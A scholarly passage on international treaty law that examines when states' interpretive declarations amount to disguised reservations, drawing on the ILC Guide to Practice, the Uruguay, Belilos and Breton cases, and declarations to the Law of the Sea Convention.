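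Staying silent harms a state's legal position less when the treaty forbids reservations, because under guideline 3.3.3 accepting an impermissible reservation does not make it permissible. In the International Law Commission's 2009 debate, a speaker noted that states fairly often disputed a reservation's permissibility after the twelve-month period for objecting had ended. This suggested that tacit acceptance applied only to permissible reservations.

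### Statements made years later

A state that wants to make a reservation must normally do so when it joins the treaty. Under guideline 2.3, it may make one later only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes the lateness. Unless the treaty sets its own timetable, a state may make or change an interpretive declaration at any time (guidelines 2.4.4 and 2.4.8). Conditional interpretive declarations follow the rules on reservations instead.

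The difference gives a state another motive for choosing the milder label. Suppose a state joined the chemical treaty without comment. In the fourth year, as the deadline for destroying stocks approaches, it informs the depositary that it has always understood "stocks" to exclude those of its armed forces. If this statement is a reservation, it is years late, and any party can block it by opposing it within twelve months of being notified. The state calls it an understanding in the hope that it will be treated as a declaration, which would be on time and which no party could block.

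A state could also join a treaty with a modest declaration and enlarge it later. If it tried to enlarge a reservation, guideline 2.3.4 would apply the rules on late reservations, and opposition from one party would keep the original wording in place. Under guideline 2.3.3, a state cannot reduce its obligations by reinterpreting an earlier reservation or by making a later statement under a clause that offers options. The guideline does not mention late interpretive declarations, but the basic test leads to the same result, because a statement that reduces an obligation is a reservation whatever its name. Finland used this reasoning in its response to Egypt's late "declarations" to the Basel Convention.

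Other parties can oppose a late reservation only if they recognise it as one. If they all take the note about military stocks for a clarification, and the treaty permits reservations, the twelve months for opposing its lateness can pass without any party doing so. Under guideline 2.3.2 the parties would then have another twelve months to object to its content, but a government that missed the first deadline because it misread the statement will probably miss the second too.

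### If the statement is really a reservation

A state may make an interpretive declaration unless the treaty prohibits it. According to the International Law Commission's 2009 report, Pellet explained when presenting the draft guidelines that a state's freedom to put forward an interpretation did not depend on whether the interpretation was correct. He added that a declaration contrary to the treaty's object and purpose might in fact be a reservation.

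Guideline 3.5.1 applies the ordinary limits on reservations to a statement that looks like a declaration but is a reservation. An impermissible reservation is "null and void" under guideline 4.5.1, whether or not other states object to it or accept it (guideline 4.5.2). If the chemical treaty had banned reservations and clearly covered military stocks, the second state's statement would have had no legal effect from the start, even if all the other parties had welcomed it.

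The International Law Commission nevertheless recommends that a state which considers a reservation invalid should object, with reasons, as soon as possible. This is sensible because a void reservation looks exactly like a valid one in the depositary's records, and the state that made it will go on relying on it until somebody objects. Making an invalid reservation is not itself a wrongful act, because guideline 3.3.2 leaves its consequences to the law of treaties and excludes international responsibility for it. The state breaches the treaty if its army still has the barrels when the five years end.

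If a reservation is invalid, Guideline 4.5.3 makes whether the state that made it is still a party depend on that state's intention. The treaty binds the state without the benefit of the reservation unless the state has expressed a contrary intention or one is otherwise established. The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound on those terms. If a body that monitors the treaty finds the reservation invalid, a state that wants to leave for that reason should say so within twelve months. A state that disguises a reservation therefore risks being bound by the whole obligation it tried to avoid. But because the state can still leave, other parties can put less pressure on it if they badly want to keep it in the treaty.

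### If the statement is a true declaration

A true interpretive declaration does not change the treaty's obligations, but under guideline 4.7.1 it may count as one element in interpreting them. The interpreter should also take account, as appropriate, of other parties' approval or opposition. Governments therefore have a practical reason to answer a declaration they dislike, even when they are sure it is not a disguised reservation. If they don't respond, a tribunal may find the declaring state's detailed reading on record and no objection to it.

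How much a declaration should count depends partly on whom it favours. Pellet's 2008 report quotes a 1950 advisory opinion on South-West Africa, in which the International Court of Justice gave parties' own interpretations "considerable probative value" when a party acknowledges its own obligations in them. A state's reading of a treaty is credible when it goes against that state's interest. The opinion gives much less support to a state whose declaration relieves it of a duty, as most of the declarations that cause trouble do.

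A declaration can gain authority if all the other parties approve it, because under guideline 4.7.3 it then "may constitute an agreement" on what the treaty means. Silence alone does not count as approval, so each government has to state its approval or, exceptionally, show it by its conduct. In a treaty with 170 parties, the declaring state would need 169 approvals, and Pellet could find only two approvals in all of state practice. A state that wants its reading to become the agreed one would do better to negotiate it into the text.

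A state can change or withdraw its own declaration, but Guideline 4.7.2 protects other parties that have relied on the original version. If several governments had built plants for chemical breakdown because the first state declared that this method counted, that state could not expect a later, narrower interpretation to carry the usual weight.

### Who decides

A recharacterization is one government's opinion. It affects how that government treats the statement in its dealings with the declaring state, but it does not bind the declaring state or anyone else. Guideline 2.9.3 adds only that a recharacterizing state "should take into account" the guidelines on classification. Under guideline 3.2, courts and monitoring bodies may also assess reservations within their own powers, and the parties to a dispute must comply with a court's ruling on a reservation if the court has the authority to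 bind them.

A state that is unsure how to classify a statement can respond in the alternative, objecting to it as a reservation and adding that, if it is only an interpretation, the interpretation is wrong. Under guideline 4.7.1, interpreters should consider approval and opposition, but the guideline does not mention recharacterization. A state that disputes only the classification may therefore leave some doubt about whether it also rejected the interpretation.

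The depositary receives every statement but checks only its form, so it does not settle the matter. If a statement's author disagrees with the depositary about how it is performing its functions, guideline 2.1.7 requires the depositary to refer the question to the other states or to the relevant organization. Written declarations should follow the same procedure. An earlier proposal would have required depositaries to challenge manifestly impermissible reservations, but the International Law Commission's final text contains no such duty.

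Governments tend to defend the limits on the depositary's role. In January 2015, in a note about Palestine's accession to the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, Canada stressed the depositary's "technical and administrative role" and maintained that legal questions were for the parties. According to the Treaty Database's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, a record kept by the Dutch government, Canada then gave its own view that Palestine could not join. A depositary that ruled on such questions would soon be in a dispute with a member state. But because the depositary stays neutral, each foreign ministry has to read every declaration itself, and a small ministry may not have anyone to do it.

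### Uruguay and the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court to try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its Article 120 reads, "No reservations may be made to this Statute." In a commentary on the article, Klamberg (2016) writes that it looks easy to apply but has led to cumbersome decisions about declarations.

The United States, France, Russia and some Arab states criticized a 1997 draft of the ban on reservations, and the negotiators in Rome could not agree until the conference's steering group proposed excluding reservations altogether. Amnesty International's *International Criminal Court* (2005) quotes two delegates who worked on the clause. They recalled that the states wanting a right to make reservations often feared that some detail in the definitions of crimes would cause them acute political problems at home.

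Uruguay's declaration came out of similar domestic politics. In 2002 its president sent the Statute to the National Assembly with six interpretive declarations. According to Amnesty International, these included statements that amnesties should not count as unwillingness to prosecute and that immunities protected certain officials. The Assembly rejected all six and, after an intense debate, agreed on a single compromise text.

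In that text, dated 28 June 2002, Uruguay undertook to apply the Statute "to the full extent of the powers of the State", insofar as the state was competent, and "in strict accordance with the Constitutional provisions of the Republic". This sentence was the problem. The second sentence concerned only domestic work, promising that within six months the executive would send the legislature a bill on procedures for applying the Statute.

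Eight European states treated the declaration as a reservation and objected to it between 7 July and 29 August 2003. Sweden and Germany acted first, followed by the Netherlands and Finland a day later, and then by Ireland, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Norway. All eight relied on Article 120. Sweden complained that a general reference to national law, without details, made it unclear how far Uruguay considered itself bound. Finland and Ireland pointed out that a state may not use its national law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. The United Kingdom applied the Vienna definition of a reservation almost word for word, concluding that the declaration purported "to exclude or modify the legal effects" of the Statute for Uruguay.

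All eight objecting states specified that the Statute would remain in force between them and Uruguay, and six of them (all but Germany and the United Kingdom) added that Uruguay would not benefit from its reservation. The Guide later adopted this outcome as its presumption in guideline 4.5.3. The objections came more than a year after the declaration, but the twelve-month period for objecting runs from notification, and in any case Article 120 made the reservation void even without objections.

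Uruguay replied on 21 July 2003, when only the first four objections had arrived. It denied having made a reservation "of any kind". It explained that its constitution ranked above its other laws, but that Parliament had approved the Statute in terms fully compatible with that constitution. It also argued that the declaration did not affect the Statute's operation, because the Court acts only where national courts do not.

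The eight governments had the stronger argument, because Uruguay's reply does not address the wording of its declaration. The declaration does not interpret any term of the Statute. It sets an upper limit on performance, and the constitution would prevail if it ever conflicted with the Statute. The point about national courts doesn't help Uruguay much either, because it concerns when the Court may take a case and leaves open what Uruguay must do once the Court has taken one and asks for a suspect. Uruguay's defence is still better than it may look. Every state applies treaties through its own constitution, and if Uruguay's did not conflict with the Statute, the declaration took nothing away. Uruguay could also have argued that Article 120 counted in its favour, since a statement made under a ban on reservations is presumed not to be one.

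Uruguay withdrew the declaration on 26 February 2008. In its note, as the Treaty Database reproduces it, Uruguay recounted how the declaration came about but gave no reason for withdrawing it, so it is unclear how much the objections influenced the decision. If the objectors were right, the withdrawal had no legal effect, because the Statute had bound Uruguay in full from the beginning. The withdrawal did remove a sentence that a Uruguayan official or judge might have relied on.

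The same eight governments did not object to other declarations. No state objected to the one Australia made on ratifying in 2002, which it described as "not a reservation". Australia declared that it would surrender nobody until it had a full opportunity to investigate or prosecute the case itself, and that Australian law required a certificate from the Attorney-General. It also stated its understanding that the offences in the Statute would be interpreted and applied in a way that accords with Australian law. This understanding is at least as open to criticism as Uruguay's promise, because it would make the definitions of the crimes depend on one party's legislation.

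Amnesty International argued that this silence was not consent, and made the same point about declarations by Colombia, France, Malta and the United Kingdom, which had itself objected to Uruguay's. It relied partly on the special character of human rights treaties, which protect individuals and are not merely exchanges of promises between states. The same conclusion follows from the Guide without that argument. If the Australian statement is a reservation, it is void under any treaty that forbids reservations, and if it is a declaration, silence does not approve it. The uneven response still matters in practice, because Uruguay had to defend itself in public and eventually gave way, while Australia never had to explain its understanding to another government.

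### Pakistan and the Terrorist Bombings Convention

When Pakistan joined the International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings on 13 August 2002, it declared that the Convention did not apply to struggles, "including armed struggle", for self-determination against foreign occupation or domination. Pakistan called this an interpretation. It cited Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm (a rule of international law from which states may not depart), and argued that self-determination is such a norm.

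Pellet's 2008 report counts nineteen states that reacted and names eighteen of them. They were a more varied group than Uruguay's critics and included India, Israel, Japan and the United States as well as many European countries. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*, a record of the treaty and the statements made about it, contains nearly identical objections by Australia, Austria and Canada. The three states call the declaration a reservation meant to limit the convention's scope unilaterally, and describe the convention's purpose as suppressing terrorist bombings "irrespective of where they take place and of who carries them out".

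Pakistan's declaration was easier to classify than Uruguay's, because a statement that nothing in a treaty applies to a whole class of conflicts excludes the treaty's legal effect on its face. Showing that it was impermissible was harder, because the Terrorist Bombings Convention has no equivalent of Article 120. The objectors had to show both that Pakistan had made a reservation and that the reservation was incompatible with the convention's object and purpose. They found good support in Article 5, which requires parties to ensure that the crimes the convention covers are "under no circumstances justifiable" by political, ideological or similar considerations. An exemption for armed struggle in a political cause conflicts directly with that requirement.

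Pakistan's argument from Article 53 does not justify the declaration. If the convention conflicted with a peremptory norm, Article 53 would make the convention void for everyone rather than exempt one party. A people's right to self-determination also does not obviously include a right to bomb the public places that the convention protects.

Australia and Austria, like Uruguay's critics, kept the treaty in force with the state they were criticizing. Six of the states objecting to Uruguay's declaration had added that Uruguay would not benefit from its reservation, but Australia and Austria did not say this about Pakistan. Under the Guide, the omission makes no difference if the reservation is invalid, because Pakistan would be a full party without the reservation unless it had shown a contrary intention. However, Pakistan can still deny that its statement is a reservation, and the United Nations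 still lists the declaration in its record of the convention.

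## How courts and arbitrators have unmasked declarations

Between 1977 and 1989, four bodies had to decide whether a state's statement was a reservation or only an interpretation. In each case, the state that made the statement argued that it was a reservation. The treaties allowed reservations, at least to the articles in dispute, and a valid reservation would protect the state whatever the article meant. An interpretation would protect it only if the judges agreed with that interpretation. When a treaty prohibits reservations, a state instead has reason to argue that its statement is only an interpretation.

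### France and the continental shelf, 1977

Under Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, neighbouring states that cannot agree on a seabed boundary use a line equidistant from their coasts, unless "special circumstances" justify another. The Convention allows reservations to Article 6 but not to its first three articles. When France joined, it attached several conditions to Article 6. Under the third, it would not accept an equidistance line in areas where, in its opinion, special circumstances existed. It named these areas, including the Bay of Granville, near the Channel Islands.

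Britain and France later took their seabed boundary to arbitration, where Britain argued that the third condition was only an interpretive declaration. This was a reasonable argument, because Article 6 itself mentions special circumstances, and a state that says where it sees them may only be applying the article. *Third report on reservations to treaties* (Pellet, 1998) quotes the tribunal's decision of 30 June 1977, which held that the condition was a reservation because, "according to its terms", it appeared "to go beyond mere interpretation". Under the condition, France would refuse an equidistance line in the bay even if it was wrong about the special circumstances there.

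Britain had rejected the reservation, so the tribunal held that Article 6 did not apply between the two countries to the extent of the reservation. It applied customary law to the areas concerned. The tribunal described the question as one of the two states' "respective intentions", but it determined those intentions from the text, without using French preparatory papers.

### Temeltasch and the interpreter's bill, 1982

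Switzerland ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in November 1974 with two reservations and two interpretive declarations. Both declarations concerned Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial. Article 64 allowed a state to make a reservation to a particular provision if a law already in force conflicted with it. The reservation could not be "of a general character", and the state had to include a brief statement of the law concerned.

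In one declaration, Switzerland said it did not read an accused person's right to free legal assistance and a free interpreter as permanently excusing that person from the cost. According to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body in which governments sit, Alparslan Temeltasch complained in 1980 that he had been made to pay part of his interpreters' fees.

The classification mattered a great deal to the applicant because the European Court of Human Rights had held in a 1978 case against Germany that "free" meant permanently free. The Swiss statement was therefore wrong as an interpretation, but Switzerland argued that it had the effect of a reservation.

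The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the Court, agreed with Switzerland on 5 May 1982. It held that a declaration counts as a reservation, whatever its name, if the state presents it as "a condition of its consent to be bound" and intends it to exclude or alter the legal effect of a provision. The Commission thought the wording alone showed this intention, and the papers the Swiss government had sent to parliament before ratification supported that conclusion. The Commission also found the reservation valid, although Switzerland had not included a statement of the law concerned, and Temeltasch lost.

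### Belilos and the Lausanne fine, 1988

The other Swiss declaration reached the Court six years later. Police in Lausanne had reported Marlène Belilos, a student, for joining an unauthorised street demonstration in April 1981. She denied being there, and her former husband testified that he had been with her in a café, handing over maintenance for their child. The Police Board, a single municipal official from police headquarters, did not believe them and fined her 120 francs.

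Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The Swiss courts that heard Marlène Belilos's appeals could not fully re-examine the facts. They held that their limited review was enough because Switzerland had declared that the guarantee of a fair trial was "intended solely to ensure ultimate control by the judiciary" over the decisions of public authorities.

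Before the European Court, the Swiss government called its statement a "qualified" interpretive declaration, McRae's term for one that a state makes a condition of joining. Belilos replied that it was only an interpretation, which the Court was free to reject. She argued that Switzerland had chosen its words deliberately, since it used both "reservation" and "declaration" in the same instrument. She added that when Switzerland withdrew one of its reservations in 1982, its foreign ministry announced that only one reservation remained. The European Commission of Human Rights agreed with her on this point, and thought that when a state makes reservations and declarations at the same time, a declaration can count as a reservation only in exceptional cases.

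In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights rejected most of the government's arguments for treating its statement as a reservation. The Swiss parliament had approved the reservations and declarations in a single decree, but the Court considered this normal practice. It also found that Switzerland's loose use of the two terms proved nothing. The government argued that the depositary and the other parties had accepted the statement by raising no questions about it, but the Court answered that their silence did not remove its own power to assess the statement. The wording supported Switzerland slightly more, because the original French text, "though not altogether clear", could be understood as a reservation.

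The drafting history helped the government most. In 1968 the government's first report to parliament on the Convention did not mention any need for a declaration on Article 6(1). Then, in the *Ringeisen* case of July 1971, the Court broadly interpreted the "civil rights and obligations" that the article covers. This was a problem for the cantons, where officials decided many such disputes. In February 1972 the government told parliament that it would probably need a reservation. By March 1974 it was proposing a declaration instead. It took the phrase about ultimate control from an argument that a member of the European Commission had made to the Court in *Ringeisen*. The papers did not make clear why the government had switched from the term "reservation" to "declaration". The Court concluded from them that Switzerland had wanted to protect the cantons' system all along, and had put the declaration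 forward "as qualifying Switzerland's consent to be bound".

The Commission had read the same papers and found no indication of how the declaration could work as a reservation in criminal cases. The 1974 paper, which the judgment quotes at length, is hard to reconcile with that finding. It covers minor offences tried by officials under the Swiss Criminal Code, and the question of whether a court that reviews only the lawfulness of their decisions satisfies Article 6.

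The Court held that establishing the character of a declaration means one must "look behind the title given to it". Switzerland had meant to remove certain proceedings from Article 6 and to protect itself against an interpretation that it considered too broad. The Court said only that it would examine the declaration's validity "as in the case of a reservation", without formally calling it one. Pellet had the distinct impression that the judges wanted to reach this result and reasoned towards it.

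The declaration failed both conditions in Article 64. It was too vague for anyone to tell exactly which disputes it covered, or whether "ultimate control" included the facts of a case. The government had explained what it meant, but the Court replied that explanations and preparatory papers "cannot obscure the objective reality of the actual wording". The Court could therefore use the papers as evidence that Switzerland wanted a reservation, but not to make up for its vague wording.

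Switzerland had also left out the brief statement of the law concerned. It explained that it would have had to list most of the provisions in 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure and 26 of civil procedure, and even hundreds of municipal laws and regulations. The Court accepted the difficulty but held that the statement was a substantive requirement, because it shows other parties how far a reservation goes.

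Although the declaration was invalid, the Court considered it "beyond doubt" that Switzerland was bound by the Convention, and regarded itself as bound, whether or not the declaration was valid. It added that the government had accepted the Court's power to decide the declaration's validity. The judges found unanimously that Switzerland had violated Article 6(1), because the Police Board did not appear independent and no court had been able to correct this by examining the facts.

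This part of the judgment is brief for such an important step, and it is hard to reconcile with the reasoning before it. If the declaration qualified Switzerland's consent, the Court needed to explain why that consent survived without the declaration. The Guide to Practice later addressed this question with a presumption that the state remains a party without the benefit of its reservation.

Belilos would probably have won even if the Court had accepted her description of the statement. The Court had already held in 1983 that Article 6 requires a tribunal to decide questions of fact as well as law, so the Swiss interpretation was wrong. Judge Pinheiro Farinha took roughly this position in a separate opinion, agreeing with the result but finding that Switzerland, by depositing reservations and declarations together, had done "two different things". Judge De Meyer doubted that states could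 make reservations to basic rights at all, except perhaps temporarily while they changed their laws.

### France and the Breton language, 1989

The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, had to decide whether France's declaration that, in light of its constitution, Article 27 on minorities was "not applicable" to it was a reservation. The question arose after a court in Rennes refused to register a case written in Breton.

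In the Human Rights Committee's *T. K. v. France* (1989), a teacher of Breton argued that France had made a "mere declaration" about Article 27. France called it a reservation. In *H. K. v. France*, decided the same day, another Breton speaker added that France had made express reservations to other articles and so must have meant something different here.

The Committee applied the Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation. It found France's intent unequivocal, and pointed to the words "is not applicable". It also noted that France had used the word "reservation" in its submission in the case. It concluded that it had no power to consider complaints against France under Article 27. The rest of T. K.'s complaint failed because he knew French and could have taken his claim through the French courts in that language.

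France's use of the word "reservation" in 1989 is poor evidence of what it meant when it joined the treaty, because by then using that word would help it win its case. The Human Rights Committee repeated the point in the second case, although it used the word "declaration" when summarizing France's argument there.

Rosalyn Higgins, a British member of the Committee, disagreed in a separate opinion, which Pellet quotes. She accepted that a state's intent matters more than the name it gives a statement. But France had written "enters a reservation" for four other articles, and elsewhere had declared how it understood the Covenant in relation to French law. She saw no reason to suppose that this contrast "was not entirely deliberate", and considered the content of the statements about French law "clearly that of declarations".

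Her view has more support than the majority acknowledged. Article 27 protects minorities in states where they exist, and the French constitution guarantees all citizens equality without distinction of origin. France may have meant that, in law, it had no minorities. That would be an interpretation, though a doubtful one, and the Committee could have rejected it. West Germany also read the declaration as milder than an exclusion, and in 1982 it told the UN Secretary-General that it understood France to mean that the French constitution already guaranteed these rights in full. The Committee observed that no state had objected to the declaration but did not mention the German note.

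The majority still had the better argument on the wording, because France declared that the article did not apply, not that it had no minorities. The decision is weaker in giving the French statement full effect without asking whether it was compatible with the Covenant's object and purpose. The European Court had asked whether the Swiss statement was a valid reservation, and Belilos won because it was not. The Committee's approach gave France the benefit of a reservation it had presented as a declaration, the kind of advantage Greig thought unfair.

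In later cases the Committee sometimes avoided deciding whether a statement was a reservation by reading it narrowly. The case collection *Reservations and Declarations* includes *Maleki v. Italy* (1999), about a man whom an Italian court had sentenced in his absence to ten years for drug trafficking. Italy argued that its declaration on one paragraph of the Covenant's fair-trial article was a reservation that blocked the complaint. The Committee replied that the declaration did not cover the general right to a fair hearing in another paragraph, so it did not matter whether the declaration was a reservation.

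The Human Rights Committee did something similar in *Karakurt v. Austria* (2002). Austria had worded its reservation as an understanding that the Covenant's equality article allowed it to treat Austrians and foreigners differently. The Committee accepted the reservation, but let a Turkish employee complain that Austrian law treated him worse than foreigners from the European Economic Area.

### What counted as evidence

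All four bodies relied on the wording of the statement. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave a good reason for this in a 1983 advisory opinion on the death penalty. If a state could later explain its reservation by citing its private intentions, it might become "the sole arbiter of the extent of its international obligations". Other parties also need to be able to tell what a reservation means when the state makes it.

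Only the two European bodies made much use of preparatory papers. The Swiss papers were unusually suitable because the government had published them and had officially sent the 1972 and 1974 reports to the Council of Europe, so other governments could have found them. Internal papers are riskier evidence because the state can choose what to reveal. In *Belilos*, the Swiss representative referred to discussions within the government but would not disclose them because they were confidential.

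The contrast between a declaration and the same state's openly labelled reservations never decided a case, although it persuaded Higgins, Judge Pinheiro Farinha and the Commission in *Belilos*. A court should disregard that contrast only if the declaration's wording is fairly clear. The French text on Article 27 is probably clear enough, but the Swiss text on Article 6(1) is a closer case, as the European Court's hesitation suggests.

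### One test or several

Pellet reads both the 1977 award and *Belilos* as applying the practical-effect test that the International Law Commission later adopted. The test fits the award well, and also *T. K. v. France*, where applying the French statement would leave nothing of Article 27. It fits the Swiss cases less well, because in *Temeltasch* the European Commission of Human Rights also required the state to have made its statement a condition of joining. The European Court's remark about qualified consent in *Belilos* suggests a similar requirement.

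The Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation does not require a state to make joining the treaty conditional on its declaration, and adding that requirement would let some disguised reservations through. In the invented chemical treaty, the state that exempts its army's barrels is trying to reduce its obligation, even if it never says that it would stay out of the treaty without the exemption. The Commission's formula works for a state that openly insists on its reading, but when a state hides what it wants, it is better to ask, as the 1977 tribunal did, whether the declaration's terms go beyond interpretation.

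None of the four bodies had to deal with a state that denied its statement was a reservation, since Switzerland and France both asked for theirs to count as reservations. Under a treaty that forbids reservations, the declaring state would deny making one, and a court would have to establish the state's purpose despite that denial.

### The power to decide

In all four cases, a body had the authority to decide whether the declaration was a reservation. Britain and France had agreed to arbitrate, Switzerland had accepted the European Court's jurisdiction, and France had accepted the Human Rights Committee's power to hear individual complaints. These bodies did not need other governments to object first. The complaints in the Swiss and Breton cases came from individuals who had received a bill or a fine, or whose lawsuit had not been registered.

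The European Court of Human Rights awarded Belilos her costs but had no power to cancel her fine or order Switzerland to change its law. In 1999 Trinidad and Tobago told the Human Rights Committee that it had exceeded its jurisdiction by registering a death-row prisoner's complaint, which the state had tried to exclude by a reservation. According to *Reservations and Declarations*, the Committee replied that it was responsible for deciding whether the reservation was valid, and found it invalid.

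Most disarmament treaties give no court or committee the power to classify a declaration against the will of the state that made it. There is also no individual complainant like Marlène Belilos, who contested a fine, because nobody is fined when an army keeps its stockpile. Only another government is likely to complain, and it may need the declaring state's consent before a court can hear the case.

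## Declarations to the Law of the Sea Convention

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) forbids reservations, so a government that attaches a statement whose status is doubtful must argue that it only interprets the text. Switzerland and France, by contrast, argued in their cases that their statements were reservations. Coastal states have attached statements of doubtful status to the Convention since the day it opened for signature, often to keep foreign navies away from their coasts.

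### A package with two clauses

The negotiations lasted from 1973 to 1982 and produced a set of linked bargains. Coastal states gained a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and rights over the fish and minerals out to 200. Naval and trading powers kept rights of passage through those waters and through international straits. If a state could accept the 200-mile zone and make a reservation to the rules on passage, it would keep its gains without giving what it had promised in exchange. Robert Jennings, a British international lawyer, wrote in 1981 that a package deal subject to reservations was "no longer a package or a deal".

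Other delegations maintained that they could not join unless they could make reservations, according to *Declarations, Statements and 'Disguised Reservations' with Respect to the Convention* (Nelson, 2001), a study by a judge of the tribunal that the Convention created. The conference chose to keep the package intact. Article 309 bars reservations and exceptions unless another article expressly permits them. Nelson found that no article permits reservations and that only Article 298 permits exceptions. Article 298 lets a state exclude some disputes, such as those about sea boundaries or military activities, from compulsory judgment.

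Article 310 allows a state to make declarations, "however phrased or named", when it signs or joins the Convention. The state may use them, among other things, to harmonize its laws with the Convention, but they must not "purport to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of any of the Convention's provisions for that state. The quoted condition uses almost the same words as the Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation. Whether a declaration is permitted therefore depends on whether it is a reservation, which Article 309 forbids.

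The United Nations' *Declarations and statements* lists 33 participants that made declarations on signing, 67 on joining and 40 later. Many of these declarations only choose a court or use Article 298, so the figures do not show how many states offered interpretations.

Some interpretations fit Article 310 easily. Under Article 39, military and other state aircraft crossing a strait "will normally comply" with civil aviation safety measures. Spain declared that it took "normally" to mean except in cases of force majeure or distress. The Spanish scholar Javier Quel López thought this only made the word more precise, while the United States argued that there were other exceptions. Both sides were arguing about the meaning of a vague word. Nelson recalls that the negotiators sometimes sacrificed clarity to reach consensus, so the Convention contains many such words.

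### Warships in the territorial sea

Article 17 gives ships of all states a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, meaning passage that does not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. It makes no exception for warships. Article 21 lists the subjects on which a coastal state may regulate passage, and Article 24 forbids requirements that in practice deny or impair the right of innocent passage. The convention has no provision on advance notice or permission for warships.

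A group of states tried to add security to the list in Article 21 but withdrew the amendment near the end of the conference. On 26 April 1982 the conference president stated that coastal states could still protect their security under Articles 19 and 25. Cape Verde relied on that statement when it declared that the Convention allowed it to adopt laws on the innocent passage of foreign warships.

The United Nations record of the treaty shows that other states went further. Algeria declared that warships needed authorization fifteen days in advance, except in cases of force majeure, and described this as "in conformity with" the Convention. China reaffirmed that the rules on innocent passage "shall not prejudice the right of a coastal state to request" advance approval or prior notification. Bangladesh argued that modern communications made notification "reasonable and not incompatible with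 the Convention". Croatia, citing Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, observed that no peremptory norm stopped a coastal state from asking for notice or limiting the number of warships passing at one time. That is irrelevant, because a treaty rule binds its parties whether or not it is peremptory.

When Britain joined the Convention in July 1997, it listed the kinds of declaration it considered contrary to Articles 309 and 310. The list, which Nelson reproduces, includes declarations that purport to require "notification or permission" before warships exercise innocent passage. The United States and the Soviet Union had issued a joint interpretation in 1989 that neither was required. Nelson disagreed with an earlier survey's suggestion that most reservations are fairly minor, and thought the items on the British list were certainly not minor.

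Chile reserved the right to "apply similar restrictive measures" against any state that restricted innocent passage for foreign warships. Under a treaty that allows reservations, such reciprocity would be an ordinary consequence of a reservation, since the other party may rely on it too. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the original restriction has no legal effect if it is a reservation, so Chile's response would also be an unauthorized restriction.

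Algeria's declaration is the hardest to defend. A ship that may pass only with the coastal state's authorization no longer has a right of passage, and Algeria does not base its requirement on any ambiguous word in the Convention. Its declaration is best classified as a disguised reservation. A requirement to give notice is easier to defend, because the ship can still pass without anyone's consent and the president's 1982 statement left some room for security measures. But a coastal state that turns back a ship for failing to give notice probably still violates Article 24. China's declaration covers both authorization and notice, and the authorization part is much harder to defend.

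### Military exercises in the exclusive economic zone

The exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Under Article 56, the coastal state has sovereign rights over the zone's resources and jurisdiction over matters such as installations, research and pollution. Article 58 preserves other states' freedom of navigation and overflight and "other internationally lawful uses of the sea" related to those freedoms, but requires those states to have due regard for the coastal state's rights. The Convention does not specify whether those uses include naval exercises.

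Brazil declared, on signing in 1982 and again on ratifying in 1988, that the Convention's provisions "do not authorize other States to carry out" military exercises in the exclusive economic zone without the coastal state's consent, particularly exercises with weapons or explosives. Bangladesh used nearly the same words and added the continental shelf. Cape Verde reached a similar result by declaring that freedom of communication in the zone excluded "non-peaceful" uses, such as exercises with weapons. Nelson also counts India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Uruguay in this group.

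Italy had declared that a coastal state had no right to be notified of military exercises in its exclusive economic zone or to authorize them. In 1995 it repeated this in response to India's declaration and the earlier ones by Brazil, Cape Verde and Uruguay, and said its position applied to all similar declarations, past or future. The Netherlands disputed Brazil's declaration that Article 301, which prohibits the threat or use of force, applied in particular to maritime areas under a coastal state's jurisdiction. The Dutch government replied that the article applied to a coastal state's territory and territorial sea, according to the declarations reproduced on the website of WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency.

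These two replies were oppositions, because each offered a competing interpretation. Britain went further and included declarations that require consent for exercises in its list of statements contrary to Articles 309 and 310. Nelson cites a long scholarly debate on the legal nature of the zone, and that debate supports treating the matter as one of interpretation. The zone was new, and several coastal states described it as a special area, neither territorial sea nor high seas.

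The text favours the naval powers' reading. Article 19 lists exercises with weapons among the activities that make passage through the territorial sea non-innocent, and the Convention contains no such rule for the exclusive economic zone. Brazil also assumes that other states need authorization, although Article 58 recognizes freedoms they already have. But the Convention reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, applies that rule to the zone, and never defines "peaceful". Brazil's reading is therefore probably wrong but arguable, so its declaration is better classified as an interpretation than as a disguised reservation.

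A tribunal is unlikely to settle the question. Cape Verde used Article 298 to exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, so other states cannot take it to court over its declaration on exercises. China, Russia, France, Britain and Canada have also excluded such disputes. Governments on both sides evidently would rather leave the disagreement unresolved than risk losing.

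### The Philippines and its constitution

The Convention allows a state made up of islands to draw baselines around them and claim the enclosed sea as archipelagic waters. In return, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through these waters and a stronger right of passage along sea lanes. Internal waters, such as harbours and bays, normally carry no such rights.

The Philippines had long claimed wide areas of sea under its constitution and the 1898 treaty by which Spain ceded the islands to the United States. Nelson reports that during the negotiations the Philippines proposed exempting states that already claimed a wider territorial sea from the new limit. The final text does not include this exemption.

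When the Philippines signed the Convention in December 1982, it filed an understanding that its signature would not impair its sovereign rights under its constitution or the 1898 treaty, and that the Convention was not to be read as amending Philippine laws and decrees. It described archipelagic waters as similar to internal waters under its constitution, and concluded that foreign ships had no right of transit passage through the straits connecting those waters with the open sea. The Philippines kept this understanding when it ratified the Convention in 1984.

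Australia objected to the Philippines' declaration, as did five members of the Soviet bloc, which *Reservations and Declarations to the Law of the Sea Convention*, a 1991 study in the *Australian Year Book of International Law*, lists as the USSR, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Australia argued in 1988 that the Philippines was in effect refusing to harmonize its law with the Convention, which clearly distinguished archipelagic from internal waters. The Philippines replied that October that its interpretive statements conformed to Article 310. It promised to abide by the Convention and to pass legislation on sea lanes.

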